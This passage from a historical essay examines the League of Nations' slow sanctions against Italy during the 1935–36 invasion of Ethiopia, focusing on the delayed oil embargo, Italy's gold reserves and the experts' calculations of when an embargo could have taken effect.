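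An authoritative finding was also worth less if nobody acted on it. In October 1932, Time's *Five Wise Westerners* called the report the League's last chance to escape "political and moral bankruptcy", provided that the League backed up the recommendations. By then Japan had recognised Manchukuo, eleven days after the commission finished writing the report and before the League published it.

The delay also gave Japan a new legal argument. In February 1933 Japan told the League that its promises to withdraw no longer applied, because Manchukuo had become independent and had agreed that Japanese troops should keep order there. The Assembly still voted against Japan, but eight days later the Japanese army was in the capital of Jehol.

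## How Italy reached Addis Ababa while the League was deciding on oil

The League had far more warning of the attack on Ethiopia than of the one on Manchuria. Italy spent much of 1935 shipping troops to Eritrea and Somaliland, its colonies to the north and south-east of Ethiopia, before it invaded on 3 October.

### Ten months of warning

The dispute began at Walwal, a group of wells in the Ogaden region of south-eastern Ethiopia. In November 1934 a British and Ethiopian border commission arrived there with an Ethiopian escort and found Italian colonial troops holding the wells. The commission left but the escort stayed, and on 5 December the two forces fought. Ethiopia asked for arbitration, arguing that a treaty of 1908 put Walwal about a hundred kilometres inside its territory, according to League papers reprinted in *Documents Relating to the Italo-Ethiopian Conflict* (Canada's Secretary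 of State for External Affairs, 1936). Italy replied that its troops had held Walwal for years and that Ethiopia's guilt was too obvious to need arbitration. It demanded an apology, a salute to the Italian flag and compensation.

Ethiopia appealed to the League in January 1935. The Council postponed the discussion after Ethiopia and Italy agreed to follow their 1928 treaty of friendship, which called for direct negotiation and then, if needed, conciliation and arbitration. A government that wanted to gain time could drag out every stage. In March Ethiopia reported that the talks had failed, and complained of "the continual despatch of troops and war material" to the Italian colonies. Italy said it was only protecting the colonies. Ethiopia appealed again in April, and the Council postponed the discussion again, as the Labour MP Hastings Lees-Smith recalled in a British parliamentary debate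 recorded in Hansard.

Attempts at conciliation continued through the summer. Eden later said that Britain had promoted a Council resolution in May, an early Council meeting in July and a conference in Paris in August (Hansard, 1936). In September a committee of five Council members proposed a settlement, which Italy did not accept. Meanwhile, Italy assembled an invasion force of about 100,000 men, according to HistoryNet, and League experts later estimated that it bought more oil during 1935 than it used.

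League members could have prepared sanctions before the invasion, although, as Eden told the Commons in February 1936, the Covenant allowed them to apply sanctions only once a war had begun. Eight days after the invasion began, Turkey's delegate in Geneva wanted to start with an arms embargo because studies of the other measures "had not advanced very far". During the months of warning, several countries, including Britain, had stopped selling arms to both sides. This hurt Ethiopia more, since Italy made its own weapons.

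The Labour MP Hugh Dalton thought Britain had missed an even earlier chance. At Stresa in April 1935, British, French and Italian leaders promised to maintain peace in Europe but did not discuss Ethiopia. In a May 1936 debate, Dalton argued that Mussolini could reasonably have taken their silence as a hint that Britain would not seriously object (Hansard, 1936). Eden called Dalton's history a gross misstatement that ignored months of British diplomacy. A blunt warning at Stresa might have failed, but Mussolini would have found it easier to stop sending troops in April than to recall an invading army in October.

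### Forty-six days to sanctions

The table counts days from the invasion.

| Day | Date | League | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 Oct 1935 | | Italy invades |
| 4 | 7 Oct | Council finds Italy in breach of Article 12 | |
| 8 | 11 Oct | Committee of Eighteen formed; arms embargo proposed | |
| 12 | 15 Oct | | Italy takes Aksum |
| 16 | 19 Oct | Trade sanctions proposed | |
| 34 | 6 Nov | Oil embargo accepted in principle | |
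| 36 | 8 Nov | | Italy takes Maqale |
| 42 | 14 Nov | | Mussolini dismisses De Bono |
| 46 | 18 Nov | Trade sanctions in force | |
| 71 | 13 Dec | Oil held over | Ethiopian counter-offensive during December |
| 111 | 22 Jan 1936 | Decision to appoint oil experts | First Battle of Tembien, 20–24 January |
| 132 | 12 Feb | Experts report | |
| 149 | 29 Feb | | Second Battle of Tembien ends |
| 151 | 2 Mar | Eden supports an oil embargo | |
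| 152 | 3 Mar | Appeal for peace talks | |
| 180 | 31 Mar | | Battle of Maychew |
| 215 | 5 May | | Italy enters Addis Ababa |
| 221 | 11 May | Council meets | |

Historic Hansard (1935), an Australian parliamentary record, lists the thirteen Council members who agreed on the finding of 7 October, including Britain, France and the Soviet Union. The Assembly concurred three days later, with Italy, Austria and Hungary dissenting. This left each government to choose its own sanctions, so the Assembly recommended a committee with a delegate from every member except Italy and Ethiopia. This Co-ordination Committee then formed the smaller Committee of Eighteen to draft the measures and follow them up.

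The smaller committee first met on 11 October, and the larger one expected a proposal from it at six o'clock that evening. Argentina, Poland and Switzerland wanted to discuss whether the 1921 resolutions were the legal basis for their work. Nicolae Titulescu of Romania saw no practical purpose in the discussion, and Canada's delegate urged the others to find something they could apply immediately. Eden, then Britain's minister for League affairs, suggested an arms embargo using a list of weapons that President Roosevelt had issued a few days earlier. Having a ready-made list helped both committees adopt the embargo that day.

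Proposals for financial sanctions followed on 14 October and for trade sanctions on 19 October. The Co-ordination Committee wanted members to start the trade sanctions together, so it asked each government to say by 28 October when it could be ready. The common start date was 18 November, thirty days after the trade sanctions were proposed.

Canada is an example of what governments had to do in that time. It banned arms exports by an order of 31 October, twenty days after the committee had called for an immediate ban. Its banks stopped lending to Italy voluntarily, at the finance minister's request. A second order, on 15 November, made the loan ban legally binding and imposed the trade sanctions from 18 November.

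Some governments took much longer. By the end of January 1936, fifty governments had reported that their arms embargo was in force, but only forty-four had stopped importing Italian goods. Argentina's parliament was still considering the import ban, and Peru planned to exempt goods that left Italy before 20 February. League experts found that nobody was applying the sanctions in Tangier, the international port in Morocco.

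Eden told the Commons that this record was remarkable for its "rapidity rather than its dilatoriness". That is a fair judgment of some fifty governments trying something for the first time. But they might have saved much of the month between the proposals and the starting date if they had prepared their laws in advance, as the 1921 resolutions called for.

### What the sanctions covered

The League papers that Canada's Secretary of State for External Affairs published give the full text of the measures:

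- Proposal I banned arms exports to Italy and ended earlier bans on selling arms to Ethiopia.
- Proposal II cut off loans and credit to the Italian government and to companies and individuals in Italian territory.
- Proposal III banned imports from Italy, apart from gold and silver.
- Proposal IV banned exports to Italy of transport animals, rubber and various metals and ores, including aluminium, iron ore, nickel and tin.

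A fifth proposal asked members to help one another make up for lost trade.

Proposals I and IV dealt most directly with the means of making war, but had little effect on Italy's army. Italy could make its own arms, and the committee had limited Proposal IV to goods that League members largely controlled, which left out oil, coal, steel and copper. On 2 November Spain's delegate complained that banning iron ore was useless while Italy could buy all the iron and steel it wanted, and that only Italian metalworkers would suffer. The French delegate, Robert Coulondre, answered that buying finished steel would cost Italy much more. Winston Churchill later pointed out that the League had also banned aluminium, almost the only metal of which Italy produced more than it needed. TWL Ethiopia's *League of Nations Sanctions*, part of an online history of the country, quotes him calling these "half-hearted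 sanctions".

Proposals II and III were more serious because they reduced the foreign currency that Italy could borrow or earn. But Italy could still pay for supplies from its reserves, so these sanctions could work only if the war was long.

Britain and France would not consider a faster measure, closing the Suez Canal to Italian ships. TWL Ethiopia's *Anglo-French Diplomacy, and the Initial Italo-Ethiopian Campaign of 1935-6* argues that closing the canal would almost certainly have halted the invasion. It would also clearly have risked war with Italy.

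British territories even supplied the Italian forces. Lees-Smith told the Commons in February that the Italians had received water from Aden and camels from the Sudan. He did not say when the camels were sent, but exporting them after 18 November would have broken Proposal IV.

### Six months without a date for oil

Walter Riddell, another Canadian delegate, proposed on 2 November that oil, coal, iron and steel be added to the embargo in principle. The Committee of Eighteen accepted this four days later as Proposal IV(a). The proposal set no start date, but the committee would propose one if governments' replies and other information showed that the embargo could be effective.

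Coulondre explained that the oil embargo would not begin until the non-member countries whose help it required had joined in. He mentioned "one in particular", clearly the United States. Chile's delegate objected that outside suppliers would have every reason to sell more to Italy in the meantime. He wanted to find out the suppliers' attitude before deciding.

Belgium's delegate, Suetens, warned of a different danger. If Italy knew that an embargo was coming but not when, it would spend its foreign currency on oil at once, and by the time the committee applied the embargo, Italy would have built up stocks and the effect "would be nil". This was the strongest objection to Proposal IV(a), which would announce the embargo before applying it. Coulondre replied only that members should approach the outside countries discreetly. Switzerland's delegate was willing to accept the text because it required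 no immediate action and would give everyone time to think.

The committee was due to discuss oil again at the end of November but postponed the meeting. According to Papers Past's *Oil Sanctions*, a newspaper report of 26 November, the British cabinet planned to consider whether the existing sanctions were working well enough to allow a delay. On 2 December the Canadian government announced that Riddell had given only his personal opinion.

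Britain and France were also reluctant to push Mussolini into a wider war or an alliance with Hitler. In December their foreign ministers, Samuel Hoare and Pierre Laval, proposed that Ethiopia give up large areas to Italy. On 13 December the Committee of Eighteen postponed its decision on oil so that the parties could consider this plan, according to the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin (Hansard, 1935). Public outcry forced Hoare to resign, and the plan had collapsed by the time the committee met again on 19 December, but the committee postponed the embargo indefinitely, as Papers Past's *Oil Embargo* reported.

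On 22 January 1936 the committee decided to ask experts whether an oil embargo would work. Titulescu insisted on recording that the inquiry did not reverse its earlier decision in principle to embargo oil, according to Papers Past's *Watch and Wait*. This encouraged supporters of sanctions. The Spectator's *Geneva and Oil Sanctions* (1936) described the idea as "by no means dead", and a League of Nations Union magazine in the LSE archive suggested that an embargo might begin before the middle of February. But the committee could have commissioned the study eleven weeks earlier, when it accepted the principle.

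The experts met on 3 February and reported on the 12th that a universal embargo would take about three to three and a half months to become fully effective, and that League members could not make an embargo work unless the United States limited its own oil exports. The League and the United States were in effect waiting for each other. An American diplomat in Geneva, in a dispatch reproduced by ibiblio, doubted that League members would act unless they felt American oil would not replace their own, but thought they would feel morally bound to act if the United States cut its shipments. Lees-Smith believed the League should have moved first, because American officials had favoured limiting exports in November and became less willing only when Europe hesitated.

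The Committee of Eighteen met to consider the report on 2 March, nineteen days after the experts had finished. Eden, by now foreign secretary, said Britain favoured an oil embargo. He later told the Commons that, as far as he knew, no other government had said so publicly at Geneva. Some governments agreed in private. The Irish high commissioner in London, John Dulanty, recorded a Foreign Office official's view that Mexico and the Soviet Union were strongly in favour and that Romania would probably follow.

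The next day the Committee of Thirteen, made up of every Council member except Italy, appealed to both sides to negotiate. Ethiopia accepted on 5 March. Italy agreed "in principle" on 8 March, the day after German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland and gave the League another crisis. Agreeing in principle did not require Italy to give anything up, and its army kept advancing. On 20 March Ethiopia reminded the League that it had still taken no effective action.

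The decision on oil sanctions now had to wait for the peace talks. On 6 April Eden told the Commons that the Committee of Eighteen would meet again only if the Committee of Thirteen's decisions called for it (Hansard, 1936). Three days later an MP said that the League was not going to impose oil sanctions (Hansard, 1936). When Addis Ababa fell on 5 May, 181 days after the Committee of Eighteen had accepted an oil embargo in principle, the committee still had not set a date for it to begin.

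### How Italy speeded up

For the first six weeks, the Italian advance seemed slow enough to give the League time to act. The Italian commander, Emilio De Bono, met little resistance because Emperor Haile Selassie had pulled his troops back from the frontier to make clear that Italy was the aggressor, and perhaps also to stretch the Italian supply lines. De Bono took Aksum on 15 October but needed more than three weeks to reach Maqale, little more than 60 kilometres further south, because he was building a supply road through mountains and feared going too far ahead of it.

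Mussolini wanted to take Addis Ababa before the rainy season began towards the end of June, because the rains would make campaigning very difficult and he wanted to keep up Italian morale. He also wanted to finish before the League could extend the sanctions, according to TWL Ethiopia. His representative in Geneva, Pompeo Aloisi, later said that the prospect of an oil embargo made Mussolini extremely nervous. At the end of November Mussolini warned Laval that Italy would treat an oil embargo as an unfriendly act. Years afterwards he told Hitler that an embargo would have forced him to leave Ethiopia within a week. That is hard to believe, because League experts thought Italy had more than two months' supply in stock.

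On 11 November, five days after the committee accepted the oil embargo in principle, Mussolini ordered De Bono to advance "without hesitation". De Bono answered that he could hardly go faster. Mussolini dismissed him on 14 November, four days before the main sanctions took effect, and appointed Marshal Pietro Badoglio. No source shows that the vote in Geneva prompted the order, but the threat of wider sanctions was certainly one of the reasons Mussolini wanted a faster advance.

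At first the change of commander did not help the Italians. In December the Ethiopians attacked along the northern front and tried to isolate the Italian position at Maqale. Ras Imru, the most successful of their commanders (*ras* was a high Ethiopian title), defeated a force of Italian colonial troops and reached the Eritrean frontier in several places. Some Italian observers called this a "black period". But the Ethiopian commanders had little contact with one another, and the Italians had broken their radio and telegraph code. The Italians defeated the offensive in the First Battle of Tembien, between 20 and 24 January. On the third day of that battle, the Committee of Eighteen chose to consult oil experts.

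Badoglio then attacked the northern armies one after another. At Amba Aradam, a natural fortress south of Maqale, he used 170 aircraft and 280 guns, and his aircraft once dropped forty tons of bombs in five hours. He broke the central Ethiopian armies in the Second Battle of Tembien at the end of February. Imru, still undefeated, had to retreat to avoid encirclement, and Italian aircraft dropped up to eighty tons of bombs on his men. When Eden announced his support for an oil embargo on 2 March, the Italians had already broken the eastern and central fronts and Imru was in retreat.

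Air power let Badoglio move faster without taking all the risks that De Bono had feared. An army that advances quickly leaves long supply lines behind it, and a beaten enemy that regroups can cut them. Italian aircraft, which Ethiopia had almost no means of stopping, attacked Ethiopian troops as they fled and prevented many of them from regrouping. HistoryNet considers this the air force's most valuable contribution.

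Poison gas served the same purpose. Italy had signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibited its use in war, but on 28 December Mussolini authorised Badoglio to use any kind of gas "even on a vast scale". On 5 January he told Badoglio to suspend its use until after the meetings in Geneva, except in extreme military need. About a fortnight later he again authorised all means of war, "both from the air and from the ground". The order of 5 January shows that Mussolini followed the League's calendar closely and still cared about its reaction, but would let it restrain him only until the meetings ended, and not even then if Badoglio judged the need great enough.

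Imru later recalled that his men held firm under bombing and disabled tanks with their bare hands, but could do nothing against gas, which fell on them like rain. On 13 April John Melly, who led the British Red Cross unit, wrote that the Italians were using gas constantly and that his patients included babies. Ethiopia had reported the gas attacks to the League on 21 March and asked members to consider how to stop them.

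Dalton told the Commons that gas had finally destroyed Ethiopian resistance. Gas probably shortened the war, but he had political reasons to stress it, since he blamed the government for allowing the sale of fuel for Italian aircraft. Italy also had far more artillery and could read Ethiopian messages. Some Ethiopian leaders had changed sides or were in secret contact with the invaders. In the south, Rodolfo Graziani had tanks, trucks and aircraft but advanced very slowly, and did not resume his main offensive until 18 April. Modern weapons alone therefore do not explain why Badoglio advanced so quickly.

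The last great battle was at Maychew, in northern Ethiopia, on 31 March. Badoglio defeated the main remaining Ethiopian army there and entered Addis Ababa thirty-five days later. Maychew can reasonably be called the decisive battle, because afterwards Ethiopia had no army that could hold the north until the rains. If so, sanctions had 134 days to help, from 18 November to 31 March, rather than the 169 days before the capital fell. This was easier to see afterwards than at the time.

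### The forecast of a long war

Eden said in June 1936 that military opinion in most countries had expected the war to last much longer. He said everyone had known that sanctions would not work at once, but had expected them to have time to help bring about a settlement. People with no reason to protect him had said much the same during the war.

New Zealand's newspapers, which printed many reports from London and Geneva, show how common the forecast of a long war was. On 23 October 1935 the Otago Daily Times wrote in *The League's Procedure*, available on Papers Past, that the war "promises to be protracted". The newspaper was still uneasy, because Italy could have won a decisive battle in the time the League had already spent deliberating. It wanted members to speed up the process before they faced another aggressor.

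A London report of January 1936, in Papers Past's *New Plan Suggested*, considered an overwhelming Italian success before the rains unlikely. It expected the rains to then halt the campaign until November or December, by which time Italy's finances would be "hopeless". A Times correspondent added that no European army had ever spent six months of tropical rain in tents. The report said the League could let the existing sanctions wear Italy down, or try to end the war quickly by banning oil, at the risk of an Italian naval attack. If the war was going to last another year, waiting looked much safer.

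The Auckland Star's *Prospects in Ethiopia* (1936) recognized that Italy was "fighting against time", since a decision on oil sanctions and the rainy season were both approaching. On 27 January, three days after Badoglio won the First Battle of Tembien, it called a decisive Italian victory before the rains "extremely improbable". It also warned that both sides were censoring the news, so nobody could safely draw conclusions from it.

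Lees-Smith made the boldest forecast. On 24 February he told the Commons that, according to most military assessments, Italy no longer had any prospect of winning in a single campaign, even if it surrounded Addis Ababa. He expected "a long war over a number of years", like the French and Spanish wars in North Africa, unless Ethiopia suddenly disintegrated. Addis Ababa fell seventy-one days later. Lees-Smith was demanding an immediate oil embargo, so he was not trying to excuse delay. Both the government and its critics overestimated how much time they had.

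They had some grounds for it. Ethiopia had defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896, its mountains were difficult to cross, and De Bono's advance had been slow. The Ethiopian successes of December seemed to confirm that Italy was in trouble. But they wrongly assumed that Italy would go on fighting at the same pace. De Bono's slow pace was partly his own choice, and Mussolini could replace him and permit weapons that Italy had promised not to use.

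The League's deliberations gave Mussolini another reason to finish the war quickly, because members might cut off his oil at some unknown date. Until they did, the threat made it no harder for him to fight. The forecast also treated the length of the war as something members could estimate and then fit their sanctions to, although it depended partly on what they threatened. An enforcer that needs a year should therefore be cautious about announcing a stronger measure long before it can apply it.

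It is less clear that the forecast caused the League to choose slow sanctions. Eden said members chose these measures because they were the only ones they could make effective without outside help, and fear of war with Italy limited the choice further. But the expectation of a long war made the measures seem adequate. In February Eden could describe the pressure as "continuous and cumulative" and leave oil undecided, because delay appears to matter little when cumulative sanctions have another year to work.

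### From preventing the conquest to reversing it

On 6 May 1936, the day after Badoglio entered Addis Ababa, an MP asked what Britain would do to protect the Ethiopian people from threatened Italian reprisals and from mustard gas. According to Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1936), the reply was that the League Council would consider all further steps when it met on 11 May. Dalton argued that day for keeping the sanctions and perhaps extending them to oil. He said that removing them would recognise Italy's victory, and that Italy's finances were still weak.

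Other supporters of sanctions thought the measures needed only a little more time. In a debate on 29 May, printed in Hansard's *League of Nations*, one MP said that the collapse of the Ethiopian armies had "merely" moved the struggle from the military to the economic field. He quoted a government minister, Lord Stanhope, as saying that another two or three months of the existing sanctions would virtually end Italy's supplies of raw materials.

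Even if Stanhope was right, the sanctions could no longer gain time for Ethiopia. By June, Eden knew of no Ethiopian government surviving anywhere in the emperor's territory, so the sanctions could have worked only if shortages had led Mussolini to give up a victory he had already celebrated.

Eden told the Commons on 18 June that only military action from outside could restore Ethiopia's position, and that he knew of no government willing to take it. He thought sanctions needed a definite purpose, and that without one the countries applying them would soon start dropping out. Labour MPs shouted "Shame" and "Resign". Eden was probably right that the existing sanctions could not force Italy out, but keeping them would have made the conquest more expensive and might have discouraged other governments from trying the same thing. League members lifted the sanctions in July.

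## How long economic pressure on Italy needed to take effect

The main sanctions against Italy were in force for less than eight months. To stop the conquest, they would have had to deprive Italy of something essential before its army won. Italy's main weaknesses were that it had limited gold and foreign currency and produced almost no oil.

### Draining reserves and cutting supplies

British-led blockades in the First World War led to the deaths of 300,000 to 400,000 civilians in Germany and Austria-Hungary, and afterwards planners looked for gentler methods. A CIA review of Nicholas Mulder's history *The Economic Weapon* (2022) describes two approaches. The "Admiralty way" was to stop supplies from reaching the target. The "Treasury way" was to stop buying the target's exports, so that it would use up its gold and foreign currency and risk bankruptcy. The Treasury way gained favour between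 the wars, and League members relied on it heavily against Italy in 1935.

Italy had to pay for foreign oil, coal and metals with gold or with currency that other countries would accept. If it held reserves of *R*, spent *p* a month abroad and earned *e* a month abroad, its money would last

*R* ÷ (*p* − *e*) months.

Refusing to buy Italian goods lowers *e*, but supplies keep arriving until Italy's reserves run low or sellers begin to doubt that it will pay. The effect of a supply embargo depends instead on the target's stocks and remaining imports.

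The two methods partly work against each other. A country that cannot buy oil keeps the gold it would have spent on it, so a supply embargo makes its gold reserves last longer. A country that expects an embargo can also spend gold on oil in advance, which uses up its money sooner but makes its oil last longer.

### How long Italy's gold would last

Outsiders struggled to put numbers into the formula because Italy stopped publishing economic statistics on 20 October 1935. The governor of the Bank of Italy released some the following spring. The Economist's *Italy. Dwindling gold reserves* (1936) gives the bank's gold and foreign assets as 5,883 million lire at the end of 1934, 4,644 million at the end of September 1935 and 3,395 million at the end of December. The reserves fell by about 138 million lire a month in the nine months before the war and about 416 million a month in the last quarter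 of 1935.

Trade figures offer another way to estimate the drain. In 1934 Italy imported goods worth 7,665 million lire and exported goods worth 5,232 million, according to The Economist's *Italy* (1935). London's Financial News thought that countries outside the sanctions could absorb less than a third of Italy's exports, as reported in the New Zealand Herald's *Efficacy of Trade Ban* (1935). The table assumes that they took a full third.

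| Assumption | Monthly loss (million lire) | Months from 30 Sept 1935 | Reserves run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses continue at the January–September 1935 rate | 138 | 34 | July 1938 |
| Losses continue at the October–December 1935 rate | 416 | 11 | September 1936 |
| Imports as in 1934, exports down to a third | 493 | 9 | July 1936 |
| Imports down by a quarter, exports down to a third | 334 | 14 | November 1936 |

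Every date falls after Italy took Addis Ababa in May 1936, even though the calculation starts seven weeks before the ban on Italian goods took effect.

Other estimates are similar. The historian Bruce Strang (2024), in *Collective failure*, judges that refusing Italian exports would have taken roughly a year to exhaust Italy's reserves and force it to abandon the campaign. That points to about November 1936. The Financial News wrote in October 1935 that Italy's gold and foreign credits would last fifteen months if other countries kept selling to it, which points to January 1937.

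Italy's losses in early October 1935 are a poor guide to how long its reserves would have lasted, because the average rate of loss for the quarter was about a third lower. The Evening Post's *Bank of Italy* (1935) reported that the reserves had fallen by £3.5 million in the first ten days of October, to £73.2 million. At that pace they would have run out in early May 1936, the week Addis Ababa fell.

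In December the Evening Post's *In Sore Straits* (1935) reported that Italy had offered to pay for a large Romanian oil contract with one-third in gold, one-third in goods and the rest after the war, but Romania insisted on cash. French opposition newspapers concluded that money troubles would soon end the war. They were right that Italy's finances were strained but underestimated how much it could still spend.

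The government had made more of Italy's gold available to spend. The Bank of Italy normally had to hold reserves equal to at least 40 per cent of its banknotes and other short-term liabilities. At the end of June 1935 it held 41.55 per cent, so it could have spent only a small part of its gold without breaking the rule. A decree published on 22 July suspended the requirement, The Economist reported at the time. The gold reserve fell by 266 million lire in the last ten days of July, according to the Southland Times' *Gold Leaves Italy* (1935).

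The official figures also left out a special reserve, made up of gold that Italians had given to the state and the proceeds of foreign securities that the government had forced them to sell to it. The Economist inferred that this reserve was worth several thousand million lire and that the state still had it at the end of March 1936. At the rate Italy was losing reserves in late 1935, each thousand million would have lasted almost two and a half months, so three thousand million would have kept Italy from running out until the spring of 1937.

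It is also hard to tell how much of the loss the sanctions caused. Members stopped buying Italian goods only halfway through the last quarter of 1935, and Italy was paying for a war during the whole quarter. Even in peacetime, the trade deficit was a poor guide to the loss of gold. In 1933 Italy imported 1,441 million lire more than it exported, yet its reserves grew by 253 million.

In February 1937, the Bank of Italy still reported gold and foreign currency worth £43 million, down from £56 million at the end of 1935. The Spectator's *Italy's Gold Reserves* (1937) suggested that the fall looked so small because the state had taken over private holdings. *Radical Mercantilism and Fascist Italy's East African Empire* (Turtur, 2024) describes how Felice Guarneri, the official in charge of foreign exchange, feared in July 1937 that the gold would be gone by the end of the year. By then the sanctions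 had been over for a year, and the cost of occupying and developing Ethiopia was a large part of the problem.

Mussolini responded by reluctantly cutting spending on the empire, but he did not give it up. He had already won the war by then, so this does not prove that he would have ignored an empty treasury while fighting it. It does suggest that a government short of gold may look for savings long before it considers retreating, and the formula leaves out the time this takes.

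### What the oil experts found

An oil embargo could have worked faster because Italy's stored oil would have run out much sooner than its gold. The League's experts, who came from eleven countries including Britain, France, Romania and the Soviet Union, defined an effective embargo as one that affected Italy's ability to meet all or most of its oil needs. They did not try to judge whether a shortage would make Italy stop fighting.

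The text of their report, published by Canada's Secretary of State for External Affairs, allows their calculation to be followed step by step:

| Item | Tons |
|---|---|
| Stock at the end of 1934 | 400,000–500,000 |
| Added during 1935 | 300,000 |
| Added in January 1936 | 50,000 |
| Stock at the end of January 1936 | 750,000–850,000 |
| Consumption in 1935 | 3,500,000 |
| Average monthly consumption | about 290,000 |

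Italy's oil stock would last about two and a half to three months. Oil already on its way would add another half month, which gives the experts' figure of three to three and a half months.

These estimates changed during the ten days of meetings. On 4 February the experts found that Italy's import statistics omitted oil for its armed forces, according to the Ashburton Guardian's *Italy's Supplies of Oil* (1936). Four days later, the American consul Prentiss Gilbert reported provisional figures of 2 to 2.5 million tons for annual consumption and 500,000 tons for stocks in *The Consul at Geneva (Gilbert) to the Secretary of State*. Both figures rose considerably in the final report, but by similar proportions, so the three-month estimate hardly changed and is more reliable than the figures used to calculate it.

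The experts thought Italy could save perhaps 100,000 tons of petrol a year under an embargo by using alcohol and benzol, a liquid fuel made from coal, so they advised banning sales of both to Italy. They saw little prospect of Italy replacing diesel and fuel oil, which made up most of its oil imports.

American oil was a much bigger gap. From 1931 to 1934 the United States had supplied only 6.6 per cent of Italy's oil, though almost half of its lubricants. But it had far more oil available for export than Italy needed, and its shipments had already risen sharply, fivefold according to Strang. The experts wanted the United States only to return its exports to their normal pre-1935 level. Without that limit, a League embargo would merely make Italy's oil more expensive and harder to get.

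Venezuela, a League member, was another possible gap. Most of its oil went through refineries in the Netherlands West Indies, but Gilbert noted that it could technically send crude oil directly to Italy. Venezuela was still considering the bans on trade with Italy that most members had already adopted. Gilbert understood that the experts had cut a reference to this from their draft after the Venezuelan representative objected.

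Denying Italy foreign tankers would not have stopped American oil from reaching it either. The experts estimated that Italy's own ships could carry about half of its needs from the Gulf of Mexico. If half the normal supply still arrived, Italy's stocks would last six to seven months instead of three to three and a half. Even an embargo that began with the other sanctions in November 1935 would then have taken full effect only between mid-May and mid-June 1936.

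Some governments may have welcomed the dependence on America as a reason to do nothing. On 6 February, before the experts had finished, a British delegate predicted to Gilbert that the figures would show a League embargo could not work alone. Gilbert was left with the impression that there would be no embargo. The Mexican chairman complained that the British had urged him to promote one and had then let him down. Gilbert allowed for the chairman's personal feelings, but the experts' report gave reluctant governments a respectable technical argument.

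### When an embargo would have taken effect

If every supplier had joined, the date of full effect would have depended on when the embargo began:

| Starting date | Event on that date | Full effect |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November 1935 | Main trade sanctions begin | Mid-February to early March 1936 |
| 22 January 1936 | Committee of Eighteen decides to consult experts | Late April to early May |
| 12 February | Experts report | Mid to late May |
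| 2 March | Eden supports an oil embargo | Early to mid-June |

A universal oil embargo would have had to start in the second half of December to be fully effective by the Battle of Maychew on 31 March, Italy's last great victory in the north. It would have had to start between about 20 January and 5 February to be fully effective by the fall of Addis Ababa. An embargo in November would therefore have left Italy short of oil before Maychew, while one that began the day the experts reported would have been too late even to save the capital.

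The Manchester Guardian saw this at the time. According to Papers Past's *League's Problem*, a February 1936 newspaper report, it remarked that if the League had acted with determination in November, the war might by the experts' reckoning have been "within a fortnight of its end". The experts had estimated only when the oil would run out, and the Guardian assumed that the war would end on the same day.

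The dates could shift a little either way. The experts measured Italy's stocks as of early 1936. Italy was still adding to them in January, so it probably had less in November 1935, and an embargo begun then might have taken effect slightly sooner. Rationing would have delayed the final shortage but made people feel the embargo earlier. The dates depend most on American cooperation, which nobody had secured in November or in February.

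### Whether a shortage would have stopped the army

The economic historian Cristiano Ristuccia raises a more serious objection in *1935 Sanctions Against Italy*, using the experts' own figures. They estimated that the forces in the war zone used only 20,000 to 30,000 tons of oil a month. Italy had 700,000 to 800,000 tons in stock at the end of 1935. If the government had reserved all of it for the campaign, the stock would have lasted about 23 to 40 months.

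At this rate, the forces in the war zone would have used 140,000 to 210,000 tons of fuel in the whole seven-month war, less than all of Italy used in one month. Mussolini could have protected this supply without shutting down the country. At the midpoint of each range, setting aside six months' fuel for the campaign would have brought forward the shortage at home by only about ten days.

The estimate of the army's needs may be too low. It covers the last five months of 1935, when De Bono was advancing slowly, and the air force flew much more under Badoglio. It probably also leaves out fuel for the ships that carried men and supplies from Italy. Even if the forces in Africa had used twice as much, the stock would have lasted a year or more. According to a report on Papers Past, the Italian government said that the experts had grossly exaggerated the army's consumption and that Italy had enough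 oil to finish the campaign. The government had a strong motive to say this while the League was considering an embargo.

A better reply is that aircraft cannot fly on fuel oil, which made up about 70 per cent of Italy's oil purchases from 1932 to 1934. If the stocks had the same composition, Italy held only 210,000 to 240,000 tons of petrol and other lighter products. Even if the army used only these products, they would have lasted seven to twelve months. That margin is much smaller, but it still covers the fighting from November to May.

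Ristuccia's objection is compatible with the calendar. The calendar estimates when Italy as a whole would have run out of oil, while Ristuccia calculates whether the army could have kept fighting after that. It probably could have, if factories, lorries and merchant ships at home had gone short of oil. The embargo could then have stopped the war only if Mussolini had decided that the harm at home was too great. With an army close to victory, he would have had good reason to hold out for a few more weeks.

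Ristuccia also tried to estimate that harm, using monthly data from 1930 to 1935 to model how much crude oil Italian industry needed. He calculated that under an embargo, if the United States had sent only its average peacetime shipment of about 2,000 tons of crude a month, industrial output would have fallen by 80 per cent from March 1936. If it had sent 11,415 tons, the most it had shipped in any month before the war, output would have fallen by 28 per cent. If Italy had also doubled the price of oil relative to wages, industry could have kept running almost normally.

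Those percentages deserve caution because crude was a small part of Italy's oil, most of which arrived already refined, and the model's estimates of monthly demand jump between zero and more than 31,000 tons. Still, the model shows that the effect of an American promise to sell no more than in peacetime depended heavily on how the phrase "normal level" in the experts' report was interpreted. It could have meant sales in the average month or in the best month, which were more than five times as large.

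Coal was an even less promising target. Ristuccia estimates that Italy needed about 11 million tons between November 1935 and June 1936. It had 2.9 million in the state railways' stores, could mine about 1 million and received 4.7 million from Germany, which was not applying the sanctions. That left a shortfall of 22 per cent, but industry and transport needed only 6.4 million tons, and much of the rest was used for heating. Mussolini had also stopped the construction of new buildings in August 1935, which saved the coal used to make cement, bricks and glass. Ristuccia concludes that a coal embargo would not have begun to work until the end of 1936.

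### Gradual and sudden sanctions

The League added its measures in stages, which was the accepted approach in the 1930s. Ristuccia explains that this was meant to give the target government time to reconsider as pressure mounted, and to spare the countries imposing sanctions unnecessary harm. If mild sanctions failed, they could try stronger ones later.

Later economists concluded the opposite. Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that a country loses much more when trade first stops than after it has moved workers and materials to other uses. He added that "harassed statesmen generally have a short-run view", so the first shock also has the greatest political effect. Imposing sanctions in stages lets the target adjust to each one before the next.

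In 1984, Bruno Frey pointed to the delay between deciding on sanctions and applying them. The target can use this time to prepare, and so can businesses in the sanctioning countries that expect to lose money. Frey also saw that each participant has an incentive to break the boycott, since it could charge the target high prices and buy its exports cheaply. Ristuccia notes that this incentive grows with time.

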